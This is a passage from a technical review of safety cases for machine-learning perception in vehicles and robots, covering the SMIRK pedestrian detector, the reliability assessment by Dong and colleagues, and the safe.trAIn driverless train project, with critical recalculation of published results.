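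Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but in the last row it meets only the 3% limit, not the written requirement. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian may be missed in more than 20% of the images. At most 1% of sequences may therefore have two or more misses, but the finished component has them in 2.3%. Either the requirement or the results table contains a mistake, and an assessor would have to know which before accepting the claim.

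The misses come in runs. With the anomaly detector on, the component misses about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, rather than the observed 2.3%.

### The slices and what happened to the weak ones

The developers chose eight slices in advance, some because detectors are known to perform poorly on them and others out of concern for fairness. The miss rates below are calculated from the published counts, using only images that contain a pedestrian. The counts for the more distant slice evidently stop at 80 metres.

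| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Missed, network alone | Missed, with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.19% | 3.4% |
| 50 m or more | 65,330 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| "Occluded" (touching the edge of the image) | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Men | 67,609 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
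| Women | 67,569 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The slices for men, women and children each contain a very large number of images of a single simulated person. The result for men is based on one construction worker in 616 scenarios, and more images of him would provide no evidence about other men.

Borg and colleagues examined the results for children more closely. The finished component missed the child in 4,329 images, and in 4,035 of these the child was more than 80 metres away, which they treat as outside the ODD. The component detected the child in 99.4% of images within 80 metres and missed the child in 0.81% of images within 50 metres. They concluded that the requirements hold for children too, and recorded the weakness at long range in the log of erroneous behaviour.

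The cut-off at 80 metres is reasonable. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, so SMIRK would rarely look for a pedestrian further away. A child running towards the car at 15 km/h would be four seconds from collision at 94 metres. But a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 24 metres, so a slightly late detection would still leave plenty of room.

The "occluded" slice is a more serious problem. Nothing in this ODD can hide a pedestrian, so the name refers to people partly outside the picture as they enter or leave it. The camera's 45-degree view covers only about 4 metres to either side at a distance of 10 metres, so these people are close to the car. The network alone missed 165 of them, which is also its total number of misses within 50 metres. If these are the same images, as seems likely, about 1% of the close-range images contain all of the network's close-range misses.

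With the anomaly detector on, the miss rate in this slice is three times the 7% limit. This did not count as a failure because the developers had not set a separate limit for any slice. But one of SMIRK's robustness requirements is that the component shall perform as required in all situations within the ODD, for pedestrians within 50 metres and in view of the camera. This includes pedestrians stepping into the picture. If "as required" includes the 7% limit, the result is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the component meets this requirement.

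Borg and colleagues log the result and call it expected, because occlusion is a known difficulty for detectors. They report no retraining or additional images for this slice, and they give no confidence interval, although it is by far the smallest slice. The wording of the requirements and claims did not change. Redefining the slice would have helped, because it combines people leaving the picture, who are mostly out of danger, with people entering it, whom the camera has had no earlier chance to detect.

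In the project's application of AMLAS, the log supports a deployment-stage claim that predicted errors will not violate the safety requirements. SMIRK relies on two things to support that claim: the anomaly detector and the driver, who takes over when the system does not brake. The anomaly detector can only reject detections, so it cannot recover a missed pedestrian. In the "occluded" slice, it raises the number of misses from 165 to 226. The driver is therefore the only safeguard against missed pedestrians.

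### The check for unfamiliar objects

The anomaly detector supports a claim in a different branch of the argument, that the component rejects input unlike its training data and so prevents ghost braking. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. It rebuilds pictures less accurately when they are unlike its training data. SMIRK cuts out the area around each detection, measures the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, and rejects the object if this exceeds 0.004.

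The developers tested SMIRK on plain cubes and pyramids crossing the road. Judging by the published totals, only 1,000 of the verification images showed these shapes, and the network mistook about 456 of them for pedestrians. This is hard to see in the overall rate of false detections, because nearly all the other images contain a person. The anomaly detector rejected all the shapes, so it does what the claim requires, at least for simple objects.

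The check also rejected people, adding 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of these, and his total rose from 54 to 2,600. This is probably because his clothes look unlike anything worn by the three figures in the training data. The developers list road workers among the pedestrians in the ODD, so the check rejects someone SMIRK is supposed to protect.

Rejecting an object in one image can affect later images, because SMIRK never rechecks an object it has rejected. At 45 km/h or less, the four-second mark falls within 50 metres, where all the extra rejections occurred. If SMIRK rejects the first image of the worker, it will not brake for him at all.

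*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes ways to judge such a monitor by its effect on the whole system, including how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains and how much availability it takes away. For SMIRK, that would mean weighing the ghost braking the monitor prevents against the pedestrians the car no longer brakes for. The safety case instead checks each requirement separately, and the requirement on missed pedestrians still counts as met because the extra misses stay within its 7% limit.

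The developers found that the anomaly detector could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

### Driving tests

The team also ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a basic shape, and repeated all of them with small random changes. They chose the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurs at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is to start braking.

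These tests are better evidence about the brake than any count of single images, and four of the 25 involve the construction worker. But there were only 50 pedestrian runs. Even if they were a random sample of encounters, passing all of them would only rule out failure rates above about 6%.

### What the simulator and the narrow ODD buy

In a simulator, the labels are exact and the developers know every condition in every image. They can cover a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances, and repeat any collision. The developers chose a narrow ODD so that they could finish a complete safety case, and it also keeps the grid small enough to run. Industrial partners were still very reluctant to be named on anything that might suggest liability. Borg and colleagues therefore removed most traces of who had contributed what, and added disclaimers that SMIRK is intended only for simulators.

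The data contain almost nothing unplanned. The scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds, and objects that could be mistaken for a person appear only when a script puts them there. Before the developers added cylinders to the training images, the network could not distinguish people from basic shapes. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, which could have affected the driving tests. The car also stood still while the developers collected the images.

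Some of the hardest cases for a real emergency brake, including darkness, parked vans and groups of people, are outside the ODD. *PCICF* (2025) judges that the SMIRK data do not represent city crossings well enough because they contain only single pedestrians, and it extends them with groups. Simulating harder scenes would not be enough either, because an analysis based on simulated edge cases may not be valid for the physical system, as *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) warns. Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to carry over to real vehicles and the data and deployment stages to change the most, but they have not tested this. The evidence therefore supports a claim about SMIRK in its simulator, and a manufacturer could reuse the structure of the argument but hardly any of its numbers.

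### A huge argument that may be incomplete

Zeller and Schnitzer, who work on the safety of driverless trains at Siemens, object in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025) that the argument is "huge" even with such a restricted ODD. They add that it is unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough.

Borg and colleagues had already conceded the point about size. They claim that the case is complete, which is true in the sense that all 34 documents exist. But the final argument for each stage is little more than a list of them, and the reader has to work out from the template why they are sufficient. The reviewers of the specifications came from the project's own partners, and the journal's peer reviewers took the place of an independent assessor. In a case this long, a limit that changes from 1% to 3% between two chapters is easy to overlook.

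Paterson and colleagues do not respond to the objection about completeness. They welcome the SMIRK case as impartial evidence of what AMLAS can and cannot do, and they list open questions, such as how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective. SMIRK's argument is thin on these points, so the list supports the objection more than it answers it. They also say that verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Images with people at the edge of the picture make up 0.5% of SMIRK's verification set.

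A complete set of documents also cannot reveal a hazard that the templates don't cover. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, count SMIRK among the applications of AMLAS and argue that current methods lack patterns for cars that follow a user's instructions. Developers of such a car could complete all six AMLAS stages for its pedestrian detector and still have no claim that the car will refuse an instruction to reverse into somebody.

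## Underwater and ground robots: from weak regions to a failure probability

SMIRK's developers reported results for each slice, but they didn't combine them with how often a car would meet each kind of pedestrian. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine both kinds of data into a single failure probability. They try the method on the object detectors of a simulated underwater robot and a real wheeled robot.

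### Weighting failure rates by exposure

The method divides all possible inputs into regions that don't overlap. Each region i needs two estimates. Its exposure, Opᵢ, is the probability that the next input in real use falls in the region. Its failure rate, λᵢ, is the probability that the network gets such an input wrong. The overall failure probability is then

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ.

The exposures together make up the operational profile. Here is an invented example for a robot that inspects objects on the seabed.

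| Region | Exposure | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Murky water | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Object half buried in sand | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All inputs | 100% | | 0.38% |

Half-buried objects make up 1% of the inputs and cause more than half of the failures. If they instead made up 3%, and clear views fell to 88%, the total failure probability would roughly double to 0.78%, even with the same network and test results. The total would be 0.2% if they made up 0.1% of the inputs, and 2.2% if they made up 10%. A measured failure rate of 20% on half-buried objects therefore doesn't determine the residual risk without an estimate of how common such objects are.

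### Cells with one right answer

Dong and colleagues use far smaller regions, which they call cells. They rely on the observation that two pictures in an image collection with different correct labels always differ by at least some minimum distance. If a cell is small enough, everything in it should have the same correct label. The label of one picture then also applies to slight variations of it within the cell, so a computer can test thousands of them without human help.

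They demonstrate this on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes.

1. They measure how close points of different classes come to each other, and divide the square into 250 × 250 cells that are slightly smaller than this.
2. They estimate each cell's exposure by smoothing the collected points into a continuous density.
3. They draw random points in each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
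4. They multiply each cell's failure rate by its exposure and add up the results.

The total is 0.49%. Weighting every cell equally would give a lower figure, 0.30%, because the network's mistakes lie near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common.

Step 3 needs a correct label for every cell, but many cells contain no collected points. For these, Dong and colleagues assume that the label the network gives most often is correct. If the network gives the same wrong label to 90% of the inputs in such a cell, the method treats that label as correct and records a failure rate of 10%. The regions where the network fails most can therefore get fairly low estimated failure rates. Dong and colleagues concede that their assumption is strong when such regions exist, and suggest paying people to label the doubtful cells.

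Their results on three artificial problems suggest that this matters.

| Problem | Error on the ordinary test set | Method's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mobility | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points follow the operational profile, both columns estimate the same quantity. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the networks' robustness to small changes in the input. But the gap is widest where the data are sparse, and so the most cells are likely to be empty, as one would expect if the vote were causing errors to be missed. A developer who presents the lower figure should have to explain the difference.

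### How certain is the total?

Both numbers for each region are estimates, and the uncertainty in each affects the total. Writing E for an estimate and V for its variance, Dong and colleagues combine them as

V[λ] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ]).

An upper bound with 97.5% confidence is then E[λ] + 1.96 × √V[λ].

Suppose the 1% exposure of half-buried objects was estimated from 10 sightings among 1,000 objects, and their 20% failure rate from 100 failures in 500 tests. If the other two regions add no uncertainty, the upper bound on the total failure probability is about 0.51%, and over 90% of the variance comes from the exposure estimate. Running 5,000 tests on half-buried objects instead of 500 would lower the bound only to 0.50%, while recording 10,000 objects instead of 1,000 would lower it to 0.43%. The developers can record objects without running the network.

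The variance formula treats all the estimates as independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. Exposures have to add up to 100%, so an error in one forces errors in others, and smoothing spreads the same error over neighbouring cells. With 62,500 cells, independent errors nearly cancel out, so the result looks extremely precise. For the Siemens Mobility problem, the estimate is 0.4891% and the upper bound is 0.4899%. The published bounds also match the published variances only if the "variances" are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the Siemens upper bound should be about 0.88%.

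### From a square to camera images

Each picture from the underwater robot has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers, so the space of possible pictures is too large to divide into cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each picture to eight numbers with an autoencoder, the kind of network that SMIRK used to detect unfamiliar objects, and estimate the exposures from those numbers. They then rebuild a random sample of the pictures, test small variations around each, and average the failure rates, weighted by exposure.

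This step seems to count exposure twice. If the collected pictures reflect real use, as the method assumes, common sights already appear more often in the sample, and weighting them by exposure gives them too much weight. In the seabed example, if the three regions were equally large, the result would be about 0.11% instead of 0.38%. A plain average over the sample would give the right answer. Weights are useful when the sample does not reflect real use, in which case each picture's weight should be its exposure divided by its share of the sample.

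Compression can also hide a weakness. The rebuilt pictures keep the main features of the objects but blur the background. If something in the background makes the detector fail, the eight numbers may not separate the pictures in which it fails from the rest.

Dong and colleagues treat every variation within a small distance of a picture as equally likely, which amounts to adding random noise to each pixel. They estimated a failure rate of about 6 in 10 billion billion for variations of one picture of a handwritten digit, although the same network misread 2.35% of its test pictures. This estimate covers only noise on that one picture, so it doesn't measure how often the network would misread unfamiliar handwriting.

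The choice of variations can even reverse the ranking of two networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, adversarial training (training on pictures altered to mislead the network) raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. But the estimated failure probability fell from 31.5% to 9.7%, because the network was much more robust to noise. Which network is more reliable in practice depends on how noisy its input pictures are.

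### The two robots

The underwater robot is a simulated BlueROV2 that inspects equipment in a tank and returns to a docking cage. A hazard analysis traced how a wrong label could lead to erratic navigation, then loss of a safe distance, then a collision. Engineers can turn such chains into a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, and work back from a tolerable collision rate to a limit on how often the detector may fail. The ground robot, a wheeled Jackal, recognises five kinds of traffic sign.

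Dong and colleagues trained two detectors for each robot, one in the ordinary way and one with adversarial training. The table gives each detector's average precision on test images, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by missed detections and by false ones.

| Robot and object | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater, mean of six objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Underwater, docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
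| Ground, mean of five signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| Ground, crossing sign | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Ground, stop sign | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Ground, one-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |

For the underwater robot, adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability despite the lower scores. For the ground robot, Dong and colleagues warn that accuracy fell enough to threaten reliability. The loss was also uneven across sign types, which the mean of 0.801 does not show. The detector recognises crossing signs almost as well as before, but its score for one-way signs has nearly halved. How much this matters depends on how many one-way signs the robot meets.

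Dong and colleagues plot the robots' failure probabilities but set no limit for them to meet. They would derive a limit for the underwater robot from the safety record of human divers and remote operators, and they urge the industry to start collecting those data. They assess only whether the detector names an object correctly, leaving the object's position, tracking and the timing of the detection to future work. The case studies therefore show that engineers can run the calculation on a robot's detector, but they don't show that either robot is safe enough.

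### Two claims about acceptable risk

Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use to decide how much risk is acceptable. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. A British principle requires developers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which takes into account the cost and effort of reducing it further. The French principle yields a number to meet and the British one yields a duty to keep improving, so a safety argument can put the two side by side as separate claims:

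- The failure probability is below a stated limit, with a stated confidence.
- The developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

Neither is enough alone. A sign reader that misreads 1 stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost and still be too dangerous for a car. And a robot well below its limit may have a dangerous weakness that somebody could fix in an afternoon.

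The two claims also need different evidence. For the first, developers test the finished network on representative data that nobody used to build or improve it. For the second, they record what they tried during development, how much each measure helped, and why they stopped.

Suppose the developers must show with 97.5% confidence that the seabed robot's failure probability is below a limit of 0.5%. The estimate of 0.38% is below the limit, but the upper bound of 0.51% is not, so they haven't yet established the first claim. The upper bound is too high because the weak region contributes most of the failures and nearly all of the uncertainty. Recording more objects might be enough to support the claim without changing the network.

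Better exposure data would not settle the second claim. Halving the failure rate on half-buried objects would cut the total from 0.38% to 0.28%, while halving it for clear views would cut the total by less than 0.05 percentage points. If 2,000 more training pictures could achieve the first reduction, developers who know this and do nothing can hardly claim to have done what is reasonably practicable. Finding a weak slice can therefore defeat the second claim even if the first still holds. If the developers collect the pictures, retrain, and find that more pictures bring no further improvement, finding the weak slice becomes part of the evidence for the second claim.

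Neither claim guarantees that the risk is shared fairly. Suppose the three regions are groups of people a delivery robot must detect, and wheelchair users are the 1% with a failure rate of 20%. With enough data, the developers could show that the total failure rate is below 0.5%, even though the robot misses wheelchair users about 110 times as often as everyone else. If wheelchair users made up only 0.1% of the people it met, the robot could miss every one of them and the total would still be about 0.28%.

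The duty to reduce risk may not help them either. If developers measure the benefit of a repair by the total number of failures it prevents, an expensive repair for a small group will look disproportionate. Protecting such a group requires a separate limit for it in the safety argument, like the emergency brake's 5% limit for any foreseeable group.

### Unknown and shifting profiles

One objection is that nobody knows a new robot's operational profile, and a data set balanced for training doesn't reveal it. Dong and colleagues reply that developers can estimate the profile from records of similar products, expert judgement and simulation, then correct it with data from operation. Their method estimates exposure from unlabelled pictures, so this takes much less effort than testing. They also suggest software that detects sudden changes in the profile.

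Expert judgement is a weak basis for an exposure of 1%, because an exposure of 3% would double the result. Developers can rely on it less by working out how wrong the profile would have to be for the total to reach its limit. The seabed robot's total reaches 0.5% if the exposure of half-buried objects rises to about 1.6% and that of clear views falls by the same amount. The developers then need to show only that the exposure of half-buried objects is below 1.6%, and can count these objects during operation to check that it stays there. The 10 sightings in 1,000 are not enough to show this, because they are compatible with an exposure of up to 1.8%.

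Even extensive operational records can mislead if they leave out details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) is about a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. In the paper's example, an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. Salako and Muhammad calculate the lowest confidence in the monitor consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs and the operating record.

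Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the record distinguishes the two types of failure. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the type of failure needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to be 95% confident again in the limit that the earlier run supported, while one who takes the type into account needs about 10 trillion. The second number is larger because a good monitor might almost never fail in one of the two ways, so a single failure of that type would be strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never fails in that way, no number of correct decisions will restore the lost confidence.

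The same problem probably arises when a log doesn't record the slice in which a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier comparison in which an analysis that was intended to be cautious, but ignored a vehicle's operating modes, was sometimes more optimistic than one that included them. They apply their own calculation to one version of the software and one narrow set of conditions at a time, such as a dry urban junction by day at a given speed. After a significant update or change in the environment, the old result can't be reused without further analysis.

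### Failures that come together

The formula for λ gives the chance of failure on one input, so it doesn't show whether failures cluster. Dong and colleagues avoid counting near-identical video frames by defining an input as the frame in which an object first appears, but failures could still cluster if successive objects appear in the same murky water.

Salako and Muhammad examine how this affects a record without failures. If successive results are independent, each correct decision adds to the assessor's confidence. The bound for failure-free tests in the section on search tools relied on this assumption. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes may mean only that easy conditions have persisted, which is little evidence of how the system will perform when they end.

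Clustering also undermines the case for redundant sensors when that case assumes they fail independently. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the statistical approach used to get BMW's first Level 3 system approved for driving in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Engineers estimate how often each hazardous scenario occurs and how the components perform in it, then simulate the whole system to estimate the remaining risk. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 11 in a million. Testing the car as a whole would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure.

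A weak slice shared by the sensors can make this estimate far too low. Suppose the sensors miss 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of pedestrians. If their failures are independent, the car again fails to brake for 11 pedestrians in a million. Now suppose all the misses involve the 1% of pedestrians who are half hidden. Within that slice the sensors miss 10%, 20% and 30%, and even if their failures there are independent, at least two of them miss the same person 9.8% of the time. The car then fails to brake for about 980 pedestrians in a million, roughly 90 times the first estimate. The framework treats independence as a starting assumption and includes a separate analysis of how the sensors' performance depends on shared conditions. Developers of such a system have to combine the sensors' failure rates within each slice before weighting the slices by exposure and adding them up.

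## The driverless regional train: a safety case reviewed by an assessor

The German research project safe.trAIn was about a regional train with no staff on board. Siemens led the project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025. It came closer to a real approval than the work on SMIRK or on Dong and colleagues' robots, because its 16 partners included three of Germany's TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical systems. SMIRK's developers had no independent assessor, and Dong and colleagues set no limit for their robots to meet.

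Driverless metros have run for more than a decade, but on closed tracks. A regional train runs on open track, where people, fallen trees or landslides can block its way, as Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*. The driver has always had to watch for these. The project's system was meant to detect people on the track, and objects large enough to endanger the train and its passengers, with a required range of 600 metres. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², a train travelling at about 120 km/h can stop within that distance.

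According to Meller and colleagues, the partners wanted to show how developers could build a complete safety case, not to write one themselves. They planned to gather evidence in simulation because test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange.

### Rail rules that advise against machine learning

Railway engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, specifies how strongly it recommends each technique at each level. An assessor of conventional software can therefore work largely by checking whether the developers followed the standard.

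*Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), TÜV Rheinland's report on its part in the project, quotes the entry for artificial intelligence and machine learning, which is "NR" (not recommended) at all four levels. According to an annex to the standard, this is because there is no generally accepted and proven way to verify such systems.

Röhrig concludes that developers may still use machine learning if they can justify it for the particular application. They can borrow measures from other documents, such as ISO/PAS 8800, but have to prove that these are effective enough for the relevant SIL, because no ready-made package of measures exists for any level. The rules for the train as a whole, including the EU regulation on risk assessment, apply unchanged. Shortly before the project ended, safe.trAIn's *VEHITS 2025 KS 3 Presentation* (2025) still listed the lack of a rail safety standard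 for AI-based perception among the challenges.

### Twenty-two concerns

The partners had no standard to follow, so they needed another list of what to prove. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, start from the known ways in which machine learning goes wrong, which they call AI safety concerns. They want the safety case to show that each one is absent or under control. AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, is not based on particular shortcomings, so its users have to identify them on their own.

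Zeller and Schnitzer give the list for the regional train, which has 22 entries.

| Part of the work | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Planning and documentation | Inadequate description of the ODD, poorly planned performance requirements, insufficient documentation, too little transparency for those affected, hardware problems |
| Data | Untrustworthy sources, poor understanding of the data, bias, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation, bad division into training and test sets, gap between synthetic and real data |
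| Network | Poor design choices, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, unreliability in corner cases, lack of robustness, uncertainty |
| Operation | Integration problems, problems with operational data, data drift, concept drift |

The method has four steps. A team of AI, rail and safety experts picks the concerns that apply. It breaks each concern into measurable goals. For each goal, it writes a "verifiable requirement", which the evidence either meets or does not. Finally, the developers measure, repair and measure again until the evidence meets every requirement. Some requirements involve no measurement, such as approval of the choice of network by at least n independent experts.

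Developers retrain a network many times, so the evidence soon goes out of date. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) therefore calls for a single process that covers development, verification and safety assessment. In Zeller and Schnitzer's version, software regenerates much of the evidence, but experts still have to interpret some of the results.

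Schnitzer and colleagues concede that dealing with every concern does not give an estimate of the probability of harm. Their method therefore supports the previous section's claim that risk has been reduced as far as is practicable, but not its claim that the failure probability is below a stated limit, which needs other evidence.

### Robustness of the track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues work through three concerns for the track detector, a network that marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. For lack of robustness, they set these goals and requirements:

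- Deliberate attacks on the network don't matter for this train. Requirement: a written argument, approved by experts. The project's risk analysis judged such attacks extremely unlikely.
- The detector copes with the difficult conditions in the ODD. Requirement: its performance on pictures of each condition i reaches a threshold vᵢ. The conditions are sensor noise, bad lighting, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden track and geometrical distortion.
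- The detector has no unknown weaknesses. Requirement: its performance reaches a threshold on pictures from a search for conditions that nobody had listed.

The requirement for known conditions sets a threshold for each slice, and SMIRK's safety case had no such thresholds. Schnitzer and colleagues want each threshold to reflect how likely and how serious the condition is, but they give the thresholds only as symbols, not numbers, and report no measurements.

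The requirement for unknown weaknesses is weaker than its goal. Suppose the search finds ten new conditions, and the detector scores 0.9 on nine and 0.3 on the tenth. The average is 0.84, which may well pass even though the search has found a serious weakness. A careless search that finds only easy pictures would make the requirement even easier to meet.

The choice of score also matters, because the mean IoU between the predicted and the correct track, which Schnitzer and colleagues use, gives little weight to distant track. On straight, level track, the number of track pixels beyond a given distance is inversely proportional to the square of that distance. If the picture begins 10 metres ahead of the train, the track beyond 100 metres makes up 1% of the track pixels. A detector that marked the first 100 metres perfectly and nothing beyond would have an IoU of 0.99, but it would be useless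 to a system that has to find obstacles at 600 metres. The developers would need a separate threshold for each range of distances.

Real pictures of all these conditions are scarce, so Schnitzer and colleagues propose altering ordinary ones, for instance by changing the brightness and contrast. This raises a separate concern on the list, the gap between synthetic and real data. One requirement under that concern is that the detector performs about equally well on both. Equal average performance might be a coincidence of which pictures were chosen, so another requirement is to compare the network's internal activity on real and synthetic pictures.

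### An inspection score of zero

The project searched for weak slices in a different network, the one that detects people. Fraunhofer ran this search with the Systematic Weakness Detector, which the project called Semantic Performance Discrepancy, and obtained the railway picture results described earlier.

In *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final report, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues warn that bad labels could make the method report weaknesses that don't exist, a risk that is most pressing when somebody uses the results for certification. They consider CLIP fairly good at labelling age, although most of the "young" labels that people checked in the railway pictures were wrong.

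The project also filtered out labels in which CLIP had low confidence. This makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves more people without a label. Weiß and colleagues accept the trade-off because false positives are more tolerable than false negatives in safety work. But the filter removes false positives and adds false negatives, which is the opposite of what that reason supports. The people who drop out of the search may again be the ones who are hard for the detector to detect.

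Fraunhofer's other method relies on people. ScrutinAI is a program that displays a network's results next to the pictures and their labels, so that an analyst can pick out a group, check the detection rate and look at individual cases. The project turned this activity into a score:

inspection coverage = hours of inspection / hours expected to be necessary,

provided that the analysts found no unacceptable weakness. If they found one, the score is 0.

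The person detector scored 0. It had found 849 of the 4,995 people in the railway pictures (17%), with 69 false alarms. It missed several people in crowded street scenes, found nobody in some pictures, and sometimes detected one person but not the person next to them. The slice search had given an average error of 64% instead of 83%, probably because it left out many people who appeared small.

The score is 0 if the analysts found a serious weakness, but also if they never opened the program. Above 0, it measures only how long they looked. If the plan is for 40 hours, an analyst who spends 40 hours and overlooks everything produces a perfect score of 1, while a better analyst who finds a dangerous weakness in the first hour produces a 0. An assessor would learn more from the analysts' notes and from a trial in which they look for planted weaknesses.

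The result also depends on whom the detector is supposed to find. Weiß and colleagues assumed that it should not miss people 36 pixels tall but may miss those under 30 pixels. They add that small or distant people can matter for safety, and that safety and AI experts have to set the limit together.

By a rough calculation, an adult 1.8 metres tall is 30 pixels high at about 100 metres if the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels. A train at 100 km/h needs nearly four times that distance to stop. With this camera, the 30-pixel rule would therefore exempt the detector from finding almost everyone the train could still stop for. For the same adult to be 30 pixels high at 600 metres, the camera's view could be no wider than about 11 degrees.

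### What became of the findings

Weiß and colleagues conclude from the inspection that developers should work on the difficult cases and that safety engineers should specify which people matter for safety, since someone standing far from the track is in no danger. They also conclude that the ODD should perhaps exclude inner-city areas, where the detector is weak.

The partners also used the findings in the safety argument. Each method had a fact sheet describing what it measured and its results. The partners assigned the methods to goals in a GSN diagram and discussed whether each goal was already proven or could plausibly be proven with the assigned methods. But they had set no thresholds for the measurements, so they could judge each method's contribution only in words. Weiß and colleagues expect that a numerical judgement will be possible once somebody derives thresholds for a real train.

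The score of 0 was therefore of limited use in the argument. It showed that the person detector was not good enough, which was already clear from its detection rate of 17%, but not how much better the detector had to become. The detailed example safety cases that Fraunhofer helped to write cover the track detector and a component that combines data from several sensors, but not the network in which it had found the weaknesses.

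One finding can also belong under several of the 22 concerns. Weiß and colleagues link ScrutinAI's results to six of them, including inaccurate labels, insufficient representation in the data and lack of robustness. If the detector misses children, for example, the training data may contain too few of them. In this case the labels were part of the problem, because the boxes in the test data followed a different style from the network's, which produced false alarms. The safety engineers don't know which claim the weak slice defeats until someone finds the cause.

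The project also found no established way to decide how many measurements are enough for a given property. The partners discovered that some of their methods rested on similar principles and counted those only once. The same caution applies to the slice search and the ScrutinAI inspection, because both used labels that CLIP produced. Their agreement about a weakness is therefore less convincing than it looks.

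### Four concerns that the project could not settle

Zeller and Schnitzer name a suitable method for 17 of the 22 concerns. They set aside concept drift, a change in what the network ought to recognise, because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The project could not demonstrate that it had the remaining four concerns under control.

| Concern | What a proof would need | Why the project had none |
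|---|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Evidence that results on synthetic pictures hold for real ones | Ways to measure the gap exist, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows its absence convincingly |
| Corner cases | A method of finding them within the ODD, good results on them, and a monitor that recognises unfamiliar scenes | The project had no method that was good enough |
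| Uncertainty | Evidence that developers have reduced each kind of uncertainty, and a reliable monitor | The project did not work on it |
| Data drift | A monitor that notices during operation when conditions change or performance drops | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them |

An assessor should treat these gaps differently. More work with existing methods might close the gap on data drift, but the gap between synthetic and real data is a research problem, and it affects the rest of the argument most. Zeller and Schnitzer count robustness among the concerns that existing tests can settle, but the proposed tests for the track detector use altered pictures, which still need proof that they represent real conditions. The simulated environment needs the same proof. In GSN terms, the missing proof undercuts every inference from a simulated result to the real train, even if the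 detector passes every simulated test.

Fraunhofer developed PROWL, a candidate for the monitor of unfamiliar scenes. It needs only five to ten example pictures of each kind of object in the ODD, and marks anything in the camera image that resembles none of them. Real pictures of strange objects on railways are scarce, so the researchers tested it mostly on artificial ones. In pictures based on the project's test site, it marked a car and a shopping trolley on the track. It also marked a small signal between the tracks, because signals of that type were missing from the list of objects. That is correct by the method's own definition, but a train that braked for every unlisted signal would stop too often to be practical.

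Real data were also scarce for the person detector. The recordings from the test site showed only two people, so Fraunhofer had to use a public collection of railway pictures instead.

### TÜV NORD's trial assessment

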